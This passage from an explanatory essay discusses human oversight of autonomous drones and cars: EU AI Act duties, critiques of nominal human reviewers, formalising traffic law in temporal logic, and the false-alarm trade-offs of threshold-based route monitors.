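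Engineers could program the helicopter exception by having the monitor hold back its route flag while a collision warning is active. Supporters of human operators would reply that exceptions need further exceptions. For example, the drone should perhaps move over the street, but not if a parade is passing. Each exception also gives the monitor another way to miss a real violation, such as when the collision warning is false. This seems a good reason to program the common exceptions and leave the rare ones to a person, provided the person has time to think.

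### Someone who can answer for the decision

After an accident, people want someone to explain what happened and to face consequences if they were careless. A program can supply a log, but punishing it would achieve nothing useful. Even Madeleine Elish, who criticises how organisations use human operators, thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

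Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have the power to affect it, know enough about their situation, and can choose an action and carry it out. A pilot whose stop button is broken does not meet these conditions, and neither does one who never received the alert. On this account, a company cannot make a pilot responsible just by writing the pilot's name on a form.

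### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written a version of this case into law. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
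- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The last ability is harder to provide for a drone than for software that sorts job applications. Cutting a drone's motors stops it but doesn't put it in a safe state, because it may fall onto a street.

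*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 is about being able to override a system, not merely being present. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. The law therefore requires human oversight in addition to a well-built system.

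Much of the practical work falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

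Article 14 will not directly govern the design of a delivery drone even then. The Act's Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems under the laws in Section B. Article 14 is not among them. Section B includes the laws on marine equipment and motor vehicles, and EU aviation law on unmanned aircraft (item 20 in *Annex I*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Regulators will have to add any similar duties for drones, ships and cars to the rules for those industries. Article 14 is still a useful description of what lawmakers think an overseer needs.

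### A name on the form

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, disputes the assumption behind such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested people could not reliably do the oversight the policies expected of them. Second, the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency could point to the human overseer instead of fixing the system. If harm followed, the agency and the software's seller could shift the blame to the front-line worker.

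Green's second point can hold even when overseers are diligent. Suppose a company has a drone that often misreads its position. A regulator might refuse to let it fly without a pilot. If the company adds one, it may get its permit and never repair the navigation. Adding the pilot would then have made the public less safe, even if the pilot caught most of the errors.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. They also point out a legal incentive to add a nominal reviewer, since some protections in EU data law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing". But they accept that the phrase can describe a robot whose sensors inform a person and whose motors respond to that person's commands. A remotely piloted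 drone fits that description only while the pilot's commands can reach it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but poor instruments had misled them. The accident had also begun with blocked filters, and managers had ignored recurring problems with them. Early news coverage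 focused on the operators' error.

Elish saw the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's standard automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver may well have deserved some blame, since there was evidence of inattention, but Elish objects that the people who designed the job and switched off the braking received much less.

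Certification can have a similar effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish does not think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The facts also emerged slowly, so investigators had worked out the cause by the time the press reported it. Elish's account concerns public perceptions of blame, and the law may assign responsibility differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from a software agent that services loans. If the agent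 wrongly freezes customers' accounts, EU data law still holds the organisation accountable, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed.

### What an overseer needs

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept these criticisms of bad oversight, but reply that organisations can design the job better. Sterz and colleagues, responding partly to Green, argue that an effective overseer must meet their three conditions for moral responsibility and also have intentions that fit the role. Fatigue or boredom can leave a person unable to choose an action and carry it out. A pilot whose bonus depends on deliveries per hour may be fully responsible and still hesitate to ground a drone.

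Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention when they are accountable for explaining their decisions. But if a pilot has to file a report only after overriding the system, leaving it alone becomes the easier choice. A company could reduce that pressure by asking for a short explanation whether or not the pilot overrides the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns similar ideas into questions an organisation can ask before it relies on an overseer. Is the right information available, can the person notice it, and will they interpret it correctly? Does the person have the authority and skill to act, and is there an action that would work in time? The parcel drone's pilot therefore needs to see the latest authorisation, nearby traffic and the weather beside the alert, and needs permission to reroute or land the drone without first calling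 a manager.

Gaube and colleagues tried their method on four cases, including air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring case, the method's questions revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the questions can expose weaknesses on paper, but not that organisations using them have fewer accidents. Answering Green's doubts about human performance requires evidence of that kind.

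The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly rejects "the presence of a named reviewer" as a measure. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit both to public review. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must prove what, and when. Requiring the evidence before deployment seems safer where a failure could kill someone.

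An experiment with a simulated delivery drone complicates the argument from responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch ten short flights, each of which ran into trouble. Participants had seven seconds to choose a response. Everyone saw six possible actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group, blocking the rest. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

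People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, so a company may be able to remove dangerous options without removing the operator's sense of responsibility. But in this task, the group with one option made the best decisions, and cutting the options from six to two did not clearly improve them.

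The participants were not trained pilots, and the AI system's advice was unrealistically good. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Still, it suggests that a company may have to choose between the most accurate response and one for which a person feels responsible. If software reliably picks the right action, asking a person to approve it adds little. The case for a human operator is strongest when the software can't determine the right action, such as when a flag could have any of six causes.

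Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a school playground begins 70 metres to one side of the parcel drone's route, and the drone is drifting towards it at 3 metres per second. The drone crosses its 25-metre threshold 15 seconds before it would reach the playground. A persistence test takes about 3 of those seconds, and the alert may take another 5 to arrive. That would leave the pilot 7 seconds to find out why the drone is drifting, choose a response and get the command to the drone. Moving the route 30 metres further from the playground would add 10 seconds, which may help the pilot's judgement more than adding detail to the job description.

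## Which requirements a machine can check

A pilot with seven seconds to answer a route alert has no time to watch altitude and battery levels as well, so it makes sense to give software every check it can do reliably. The requirement to "stay below 120 metres" is easy to program, "give way to traffic from the right" is harder, and "fly considerately" is harder still.

### Five questions about a requirement

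Software can check a requirement without help if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Do sensors or records supply the relevant facts? The parcel drone measures its position, but it has no instrument for whether people below find it frightening.
2. Does the requirement contain a precise condition? "Within 25 metres of the route" does, and "reasonably close to the route" doesn't.
3. Can a finite record settle the matter? A monitor has only the readings so far, and some requirements stay open however many it collects.
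4. Is the reference up to date? A perfect measurement is little use if the monitor compares it with yesterday's route.
5. Can engineers list the exceptions in advance? If the drone may leave its route to avoid a helicopter, the program has to recognise that reason and every other good one.

The remedy depends on which of the five answers is no. A company can buy a missing sensor or pay for a faster map service. If a requirement uses a vague word such as "considerately", somebody with the authority to do so has to choose a precise meaning. If nobody can list the exceptions, a person should probably review the flags. The same questions apply to software agents, whose instructions are often vaguer than a flight plan. Even when all five answers are yes, a faulty sensor can still cause the monitor to make errors.

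Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, recommend a similar approach. They start from the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, and look for evidence that could undermine it once the system is in use. For each item, engineers state what to monitor, how to judge it and what will trigger a response. In their example, a driverless car's safety case depends on its object detector. One monitor counts the objects that cars across the fleet have failed to detect, and another collects reports of changes to the vehicles. They count these reports as monitoring even though they are paperwork, so the answer to the first question can be yes even where no sensor exists.

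Sometimes it matters why a system broke a rule. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) compare a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong limit with one that speeds because its software calculated that speeding was the best way to avoid an accident. A speed sensor could give the same reading for both, but a log of the limit each car was using might distinguish them. The paper adds that German law at the time did not allow speeding even in a life-threatening situation. A rule with no exceptions is easier to automate, but it isn't necessarily a better rule.

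### What a finite record can settle

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone flying above 120 metres. If the drone breaks the rule, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. In this technical sense, "never deliver before 9 a.m." is also a safety property, even though an early delivery harms nobody.

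A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite record of the flight can prove a violation, because the drone could still arrive later. If the drone must arrive within 20 minutes of take-off, however, a monitor can report a violation as soon as the 20 minutes are up and the drone has not arrived. *ProbGuard* (2025) contains a similar rule that a car should start within 100 units of time once a traffic light turns green and the way is clear.

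A monitor therefore needs three verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided. No later event can change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". Suppose the parcel drone has been flying for ten minutes, has stayed below 120 metres and has not yet arrived. The verdict on each requirement in this table is still "undecided", but the requirements can end with different verdicts.

| Requirement | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
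|---|---|---|
| Never fly above 120 metres | Only when the flight ends | Yes, at the first moment above 120 metres |
| Reach the destination | Yes, on arrival | No, not while the drone could still arrive |
| Reach the destination within 20 minutes | Yes, on arrival in time | Yes, when the 20 minutes are up |
| Keep returning to the depot for ever | No | No |

A requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further events could produce a final verdict. The last requirement in the table is not monitorable, because a final departure could follow any number of returns, and a return could follow any absence. A company would do better to require a return at least once every 24 hours, because a monitor could detect a violation.

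When a flight ends, the monitor can settle most of its undecided verdicts. Until then, an operator's screen should probably not show "undecided" in the same green as "satisfied", because a drone that has not yet broken its height limit may do so in the next second.

### A route rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it to check a driverless car's plans, and the same method works for the parcel drone.

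Suppose the company wants to ignore brief gusts. It adopts the rule "always, within any 3 seconds, the drone is at most 10 metres from its path". It means that the drone must be within 10 metres at some moment in every 3-second window, not that it must stay there throughout. The English sentence could mean either, but the formula has only one meaning:

always ( eventually within 0 to 3 seconds ( distance ≤ 10 ) )

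The logic gives a margin as well as a verdict. This margin, called robustness, measures how far the drone is from breaking the rule. For a single reading, the margin is 10 minus the distance. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in the window, because one good reading is enough. "Always" takes the smallest result from all the windows, because one bad window breaks the rule.

Suppose the drone's distances from its path, measured once a second, are 4, 8, 12, 14, 11 and 9 metres. These six readings contain three complete windows.

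| Window | Distances (metres) | Margins (metres) | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 seconds | 4, 8, 12, 14 | 6, 2, −2, −4 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 seconds | 8, 12, 14, 11 | 2, −2, −4, −1 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 12, 14, 11, 9 | −2, −4, −1, 1 | 1 |

The smallest of the three results is 1, so the complete windows satisfy the rule with a margin of 1 metre. The verdict on the whole flight is undecided, because a later window could break the rule. If the last reading is 10.5 metres instead of 9, the margins in the third window are −2, −4, −1 and −0.5. The largest is −0.5, so the drone has violated the rule by half a metre. That verdict is final, even if the drone returns to its path a second later.

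A violation takes four readings in a row above 10 metres, so this rule is a formally stated persistence test. The margin also gives an early warning, since it fell from 6 to 2 to 1 while the drone was still complying. The company could send a preliminary alert when the margin drops below 2.

The formula also checks exactly what the company wrote, which may not be what the company wanted. A drone with readings of 9, 30, 30, 9, 30, 30 and 9 metres has one good reading in every window, so it satisfies the rule with a margin of 1 metre even though most of its readings are 30 metres off its path. A second rule, that the drone is never more than 20 metres from its path, would detect this. When two rules are joined with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, which here is −10 metres.

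Taking the smaller margin works well when both rules use metres. If the units differ, a designer can first divide each margin by its limit, as Reynolds and Hansman did with their residual.

### Sorting requirements

The next table applies the five questions to 14 requirements for drones, cars, ships and weapons. "Automatic with human review" means that software flags a possible violation and a person decides whether it is real.

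| Requirement | Who should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone stays below 120 metres | Automatic | The drone measures its height, and one correct reading above the limit is enough |
| A drone lands with at least 20 per cent of its battery left | Automatic | The charge at landing settles it |
| A drone flies only with an active authorisation | Automatic | The service provider holds the start and end times |
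| A car never reverses on a motorway | Automatic | Its gear and movement show this, and exceptions are rare |
| A drone stays within 25 metres of its route | Automatic with human review | Distance is easy to measure, but the drone may have had a good reason to leave |
| A car keeps to the speed limit | Automatic with human review | Its map may lack a temporary limit |
| A car keeps a safe following distance | Automatic with human review | Software can calculate the gap, but "safe" depends on assumptions about braking and road surface |
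| A car does not brake hard without reason | Automatic with human review | Sensors record the braking but may not record the reason |
| A car gives way at junctions | Automatic with human review | Signs and lights set the order, but a police officer can change it |
| A car stays off closed roads | Automatic with human review | The map may not show a road that closed an hour ago |
| A ship keeps clear of a vessel crossing from its right | Automatic with human review | Radar gives courses and distances, but shallow water may rule out the usual manoeuvre |
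| A car drives carefully and competently | Human | No fixed list of conditions covers every way to drive badly |
| A drone does not disturb people needlessly | Human | A microphone can measure noise, but not whether the flight was worth it |
| An armed system uses only proportionate force | Human | Someone has to weigh the expected harm against the purpose |

Half of the requirements fall in the middle group, usually because software can measure what happened but lacks a current reference or a complete list of exceptions. A requirement can change groups. For example, a reliable live feed of road closures would let software handle most closed roads alone. A regulator could also make the route rule fully automatic by banning every deviation, but a drone would then break the law if it changed course to avoid a helicopter.

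Proportionate force is probably the hardest requirement in the table for a machine to check. The international law of war bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software could check that a weapon stayed out of a forbidden zone, or estimate how many people were nearby. But civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the legal test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand as well as what the sensors later recorded. A fixed limit of two civilian deaths would be easy to check, but it would allow two deaths even in an attack with no worthwhile purpose.

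### Turning traffic law into formulas

Traffic law is a good test of how far this approach can go, because researchers have spent years translating it into logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, explain that the rules are seldom exact because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. They think a more exact version makes sense for driverless cars, because these cars record the traffic around them.

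Maierhofer's team collected rules for German motorways from German and international traffic law and from court decisions. They first rewrote the rules in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check them, then translated them into metric temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic that works with true-or-false statements.

The rule on following distance requires a car to stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a set time to restore the gap. This exception is clear enough for engineers to program. The rule against overtaking on the right also has exceptions. For instance, a car may pass a queue in the lane to its left, but only at a slightly higher speed, so someone must define "slightly" as a number.

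The rule against unnecessary braking was harder to formalize. Maierhofer and colleagues set limits on braking for a clear road and for a road with an obstacle ahead, and they excuse hard braking when the car is already too close to the vehicle in front. They treat all other hard braking as unnecessary. A car that brakes hard for smoke drifting across an empty motorway could therefore break the rule, although most drivers would call the braking sensible.

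Another of their rules is easier to check on recordings than on the road. It forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from a slip road. The formula tests whether that vehicle later enters the motorway, which a recording shows but a live monitor has to predict. The team tested its rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. This is good evidence that the formulas can run on data from real traffic, but it does not show how a live monitor would handle rules that depend on later events.

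Junction rules are harder for a machine to check. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives each approach to a junction a priority number. A car going straight ahead on a priority road gets 5, one with no priority sign gets 3, one at a give-way sign gets 2 and one at a stop sign gets 1. The car with the higher number goes first. The paper evaluates the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users.

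To simplify the problem, Maierhofer and colleagues left out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses, and assumed that the car had a clear view of the whole junction. Much of the difficulty of giving way in a city comes from what they left out. They also point out that in some countries the law may not settle who goes first when cars reach every arm of an uncontrolled junction at once. Better sensors cannot resolve that gap in the law. Priority rules matter because mistakes over priority caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents in Germany in 2019, more than following too closely (16.1 per cent) or inappropriate speed (10.8 per cent).

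Rules can also conflict with each other. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a project on overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that ranked the rules to settle exceptions and conflicts. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formal versions of several rules side by side to find those that conflict. Finding a conflict before release is clearly better than having it first come up in traffic, but someone still has to decide which rule takes priority.

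### Correcting a car before it breaks the law

Sun and colleagues built REDriver to act before a car breaks a rule. It checks the path the car's software plans to follow over the next few seconds. If that path comes too close to breaking a rule, REDriver changes it as little as it can. The researchers describe earlier systems of this kind as limited to simple requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and to blunt responses, such as an emergency stop.

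The team translated Chinese traffic law into signal temporal logic. One article requires fog lights and hazard lights on a foggy day, which the formal version defines as fog of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another article bans cars from passing a red light, but lets those turning right go if they do not hinder anyone. The formal version applies within 2 metres of the stop line or junction. A car that is not turning right must slow to below 0.5 metres per second within 3 units of time. A car turning right must be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second within 2 units of time if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres.

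Sun and colleagues say they added such numbers to make the law less vague, and that users can change them. The translation also changes the law in ways that are easy to miss. The article permits a car to turn right on red, but the formula requires it to start moving, so a monitor would flag a car that waited. Read literally, the formula would also pass a car that rolled over the line and stopped just beyond it, if it stopped in time.

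The researchers tested REDriver with two versions of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in situations designed to provoke violations. REDriver made violations significantly less likely and added little delay. However, the test measured compliance with a formal version of the law. Where that version differs from the legal text, a lower violation count does not mean that a court would find fewer offences. The method also assumes that the car's sensor data is accurate.

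Later work has moved from yes-or-no rules towards degrees of risk and importance. *ProbGuard* estimates the probability of a future violation and uses it to decide whether to step in. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes planners that relax less important rules when a car cannot obey them all. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a planner that considers rules in order of importance (the meaning of "lexicographic" here), so no gain on a minor rule can make up for a loss on a major one.

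Ranking driving rules by importance lets a car cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist without an engineer having to write that exception. The ranking may fail when the right order depends on the situation. For example, crossing the line is much more serious on a blind bend than on an empty road.

### Careful and competent driving in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. No ranking of traffic rules can replace this requirement. "Careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

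In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles. The consultation on them closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Software could check parts of some principles, such as whether a car obeys speed limits and drives only in approved conditions. Others require a car to take "contextually appropriate action" or to be considerate around pedestrians. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Respondents instead described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly.

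That call for evidence received 80 responses. The Department for Transport's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*, shows that they differed widely. One respondent proposed measuring the standard with a model based on speed, space, surprise and consequence. Another said the standard was unworkable as a criterion for approving vehicles. Many wanted companies to report near misses, and some asked the government to define the term.

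The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, whereas the safety figures that the department quotes for the American company Waymo are based on 56.7 million driverless miles. Collision rates also vary between types of road and are available only after cars are in use. Even a good rate would describe the whole fleet and would not show whether a particular car drove carefully past a school.

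*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a report by the research company TRL for the department, had already set out how Britain might monitor driverless pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph. The researchers found 165 relevant rules in the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads, and judged that a monitor could check 149 of them (90 per cent) by comparing a measurement with a threshold. This looks like strong support for automation.

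According to the same report, however, a review of the law had rejected as infeasible a "digital road rules book" covering every situation. The two findings are compatible because a rule about leaving enough space can have an obvious measure, distance, even if no single threshold is right on every road. Perren and colleagues found that even time to collision, a standard warning measure, needs different thresholds in different places. The 90 per cent is also a judgement about the written rules, not a detection rate from vehicles in service.

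A driverless car cannot be relied on to report all its own offences. It should be designed to avoid any offence it can detect, so the offences it does commit will usually be ones it cannot detect directly. If it misses a red light, for example, it will drive through and log nothing unusual. It might still log an offence if it exceeds its limits in an emergency or detects a mistake a moment later. A monitor that shares the car's sensors and map has the same weakness, as does a route flag that shares the drone's position estimate.

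The team's study of hazards supports the same conclusion. The team listed 330 types of dangerous event short of a collision, such as harsh turns and near misses, and compared them with the proposed automatic triggers. The triggers had no realistic chance of detecting 19 of them, all near collisions in which the car had failed to perceive something properly. For the rest, the team assessed only whether a trigger could plausibly detect the event, not how reliably it would.

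Perren and colleagues therefore recommend gathering evidence from outside the car. Staff can inspect vehicles for unexplained damage, police can pass on offences recorded by roadside cameras, and the public can report what they see. If a shuttle runs over someone's foot, that person's report may be the only evidence of it. However, public reporting could also overwhelm a company with irrelevant complaints, and the team found no comparable scheme to help them estimate how useful the reports would be.

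In this framework, people mostly investigate after an event. A 2018 British law counted a vehicle as driving itself only if it did not need an individual to control or monitor it, so a company that relied on someone constantly watching for errors would weaken its claim that the vehicle was self-driving. The manufacturer would instead investigate events that triggers or outside reports had identified, and a regulator could respond with anything from a warning to withdrawing the vehicle's authorisation.

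### Making vague rules measurable

Supporters of automation can reply that vagueness is temporary. Courts already turn "careful" into decisions about particular speeds and distances, and engineers could collect those decisions into thresholds. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024) describes another method, which derives thresholds for ambiguous traffic laws from how people drive. The researchers tested their monitor on recordings of Chinese drivers and on a real vehicle.

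The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. A car can measure that distance, and it gives engineers a specific target, unlike an instruction to "leave plenty of room".

Suppose a monitor flags any car that passes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of clearance. One car passes a wobbling child on a bicycle at 1.6 metres and 30 mph, through a deep puddle. Another passes an adult cyclist at 1.4 metres and walking pace, in a traffic jam, after the cyclist has waved it on. The monitor flags only the second car, although the first drove worse. Engineers could add conditions for age, puddles and hand signals, but a careful driver also responds to things that nobody thought to list. A vague standard such as "pass cyclists with care" covers those unlisted cases.

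A monitor that learns its thresholds from real driving may also classify tailgating as normal if most drivers on a road follow too closely. To limit this, the British draft principles require comparisons with drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. But someone has to pick out those drivers, which takes some of the judgement that the threshold was supposed to replace.

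A measurement can also reward the wrong behaviour. Perren and colleagues point out that insurers' driving monitors may treat braking hard for a child who runs into the road the same as braking hard because the driver was distracted. If regulators counted hard stops, a company that tuned its cars to brake gently in response could make them more dangerous.

Choosing a threshold also moves a decision from judges to engineers. A judge who finds a driver careless has to give reasons in public, and the driver can appeal, but an engineer who sets the fog threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.4 may change what thousands of cars do without anyone outside the company noticing. Publishing the thresholds and having a regulator approve them would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't solve the problem of cases that nobody foresaw.

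It seems better to keep the vague standard as the requirement and use measurements to choose which journeys a person should review. Nobody would then review a careless journey that stays within every threshold, but a company can address this weakness by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged journeys.

Suppose a fleet makes 20,000 journeys a day and its triggers flag 200 of them. Reviewers also examine 100 of the remaining 19,800, chosen at random, and judge two of them careless. That suggests about 400 careless unflagged journeys a day, twice the number the triggers flagged. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,400, so the company would need to repeat the exercise for several weeks before relying on the estimate.

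## How automatic flags fail

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged journeys can reveal misses. The false alarm rate depends largely on the threshold, and a company can estimate that rate for a route flag before the first flight.

### A threshold worked through

Suppose the parcel drone is on its route and the monitor receives a position reading every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The errors in these readings are independent and normally distributed, with 95 per cent of the readings within 10 metres of the route. Every flag is a false alarm because the drone is where it should be.

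With a threshold of 10 metres, 5 per cent of the 360 readings an hour fall outside it, which gives 18 false alarms an hour. In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of readings lie within 1.96 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the centre. One standard deviation is therefore 5.1 metres here, and 20 metres is 3.92 standard deviations. About one reading in 11,300 falls that far out, so a 20-metre threshold gives one false alarm in 31 hours. Doubling the threshold cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 500.

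At a base rate of one real deviation per 1,000 flight hours, the 20-metre monitor still raises about 32 false alarms for each true one. At 10 metres, the ratio is 18,000 to one. A company with 200 drones in the air would receive about six false alarms an hour at 20 metres, and a true one every five hours.

On these assumptions, widening the threshold by a few metres greatly increases the share of flags that are true. About half are true at 24 metres, and about three-quarters at 25 metres, the threshold in the earlier examples. But a wider threshold delays the alert, and the improvement depends heavily on the bell curve being right.

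### What a wider threshold costs

A drone flying at 15 metres per second moves away from its route at 7.5 metres per second if it is 30 degrees off course, and at 1.3 metres per second if it is 5 degrees off course. The table shows how long a drone that starts on its route takes to reach three possible thresholds at each angle.

| Direction error | 10 metres | 20 metres | 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
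| 30 degrees | 1.3 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 degrees | 7.6 seconds | 15.3 seconds | 19.1 seconds |

The monitor then has to wait for its next reading, which may be almost ten seconds away. The drone that is 30 degrees off course travels 75 metres sideways between readings, so taking readings more often would help much more than choosing a threshold of 10 metres instead of 20. The threshold matters more for the slower drift.

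The choice of threshold matters most when a drone settles a short distance to one side of its route. If the drone flies steadily 15 metres off its route, with the same scatter as before, 84 per cent of readings exceed 10 metres but only 16 per cent exceed 20 metres. A monitor with a 20-metre threshold takes about a minute on average to raise its first flag. With a 25-metre threshold, the average wait is nearly seven minutes, by which time the drone may have delivered its parcel.

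A persistence test can also reduce false alarms. If the monitor keeps the 10-metre threshold but requires three successive readings outside it, the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 360 an hour, or about one every 22 hours. The two extra readings delay the flag by 20 seconds. In that time the drone 30 degrees off course moves another 150 metres sideways, and the one 5 degrees off moves another 26 metres. Raising the threshold to 20 metres gives fewer false alarms and adds less than eight seconds of delay in either case, so it is the better choice here.

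The company could improve the persistence test, without delaying the flag any further, by requiring all three readings to fall on the same side of the route. A wrong heading pushes a drone to one side, while random errors fall on both, so this change would cut false alarms to about one every 89 hours. Reynolds and Hansman suggest that air traffic control monitors similarly consider a deviation's sign and rate of change as well as its size.

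Taking readings every second would cut the extra delay from 20 seconds to two. However, position errors a second apart are usually similar, and the calculation for three successive readings holds only if the errors are independent.

### Clustered errors and heavy tails

Errors in satellite positioning often last. If a tall building blocks part of the sky, the error may persist for as long as the drone stays beside it. A crude model holds each error constant for a minute and then replaces it with a new random value. The drone then has 60 independent errors an hour instead of 360.

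Five per cent of those errors still exceed 10 metres, but they now cause three false alarms an hour, each lasting a minute, instead of 18 brief ones. The persistence test no longer reduces false alarms, because a large error affects six readings in a row. With the test, there are still three an hour, about 67 times the earlier rate of one every 22 hours.

A different problem arises when the distribution of errors has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than the bell curve predicts. Suppose 99 per cent of readings behave as before, but the other 1 per cent come from a bell curve three times as wide, perhaps because of reflected satellite signals. The table compares the false alarm rates.

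| Errors | Threshold of 10 metres | Threshold of 20 metres | Three readings in a row beyond 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 18 an hour | One in 31 hours | One in 22 hours |
| Normal, but constant for a minute at a time | 3 an hour | One in 190 hours | 3 an hour |
| Independent, with heavy tails | 20 an hour | One in 1.4 hours | One in 17 hours |

The heavy tails barely change the false alarm rate at a 10-metre threshold, so a company that checked only its 95 per cent figure would probably not notice them. At 20 metres, they make false alarms more than 20 times as common as the bell curve predicts, and only about one flag in 700 is true. Even a 30-metre threshold would give a false alarm every five or six hours, while the bell curve predicts one in about 680,000 hours.

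A persistence test works well against isolated wild readings but badly against errors that last, which a wider threshold handles better. A company needs recordings from its own drones to find out which kind of error they produce. An afternoon of flying can show whether 95 per cent of readings fall within 10 metres, but confirming a rate of one false alarm in 31 hours takes hundreds of hours of flying.

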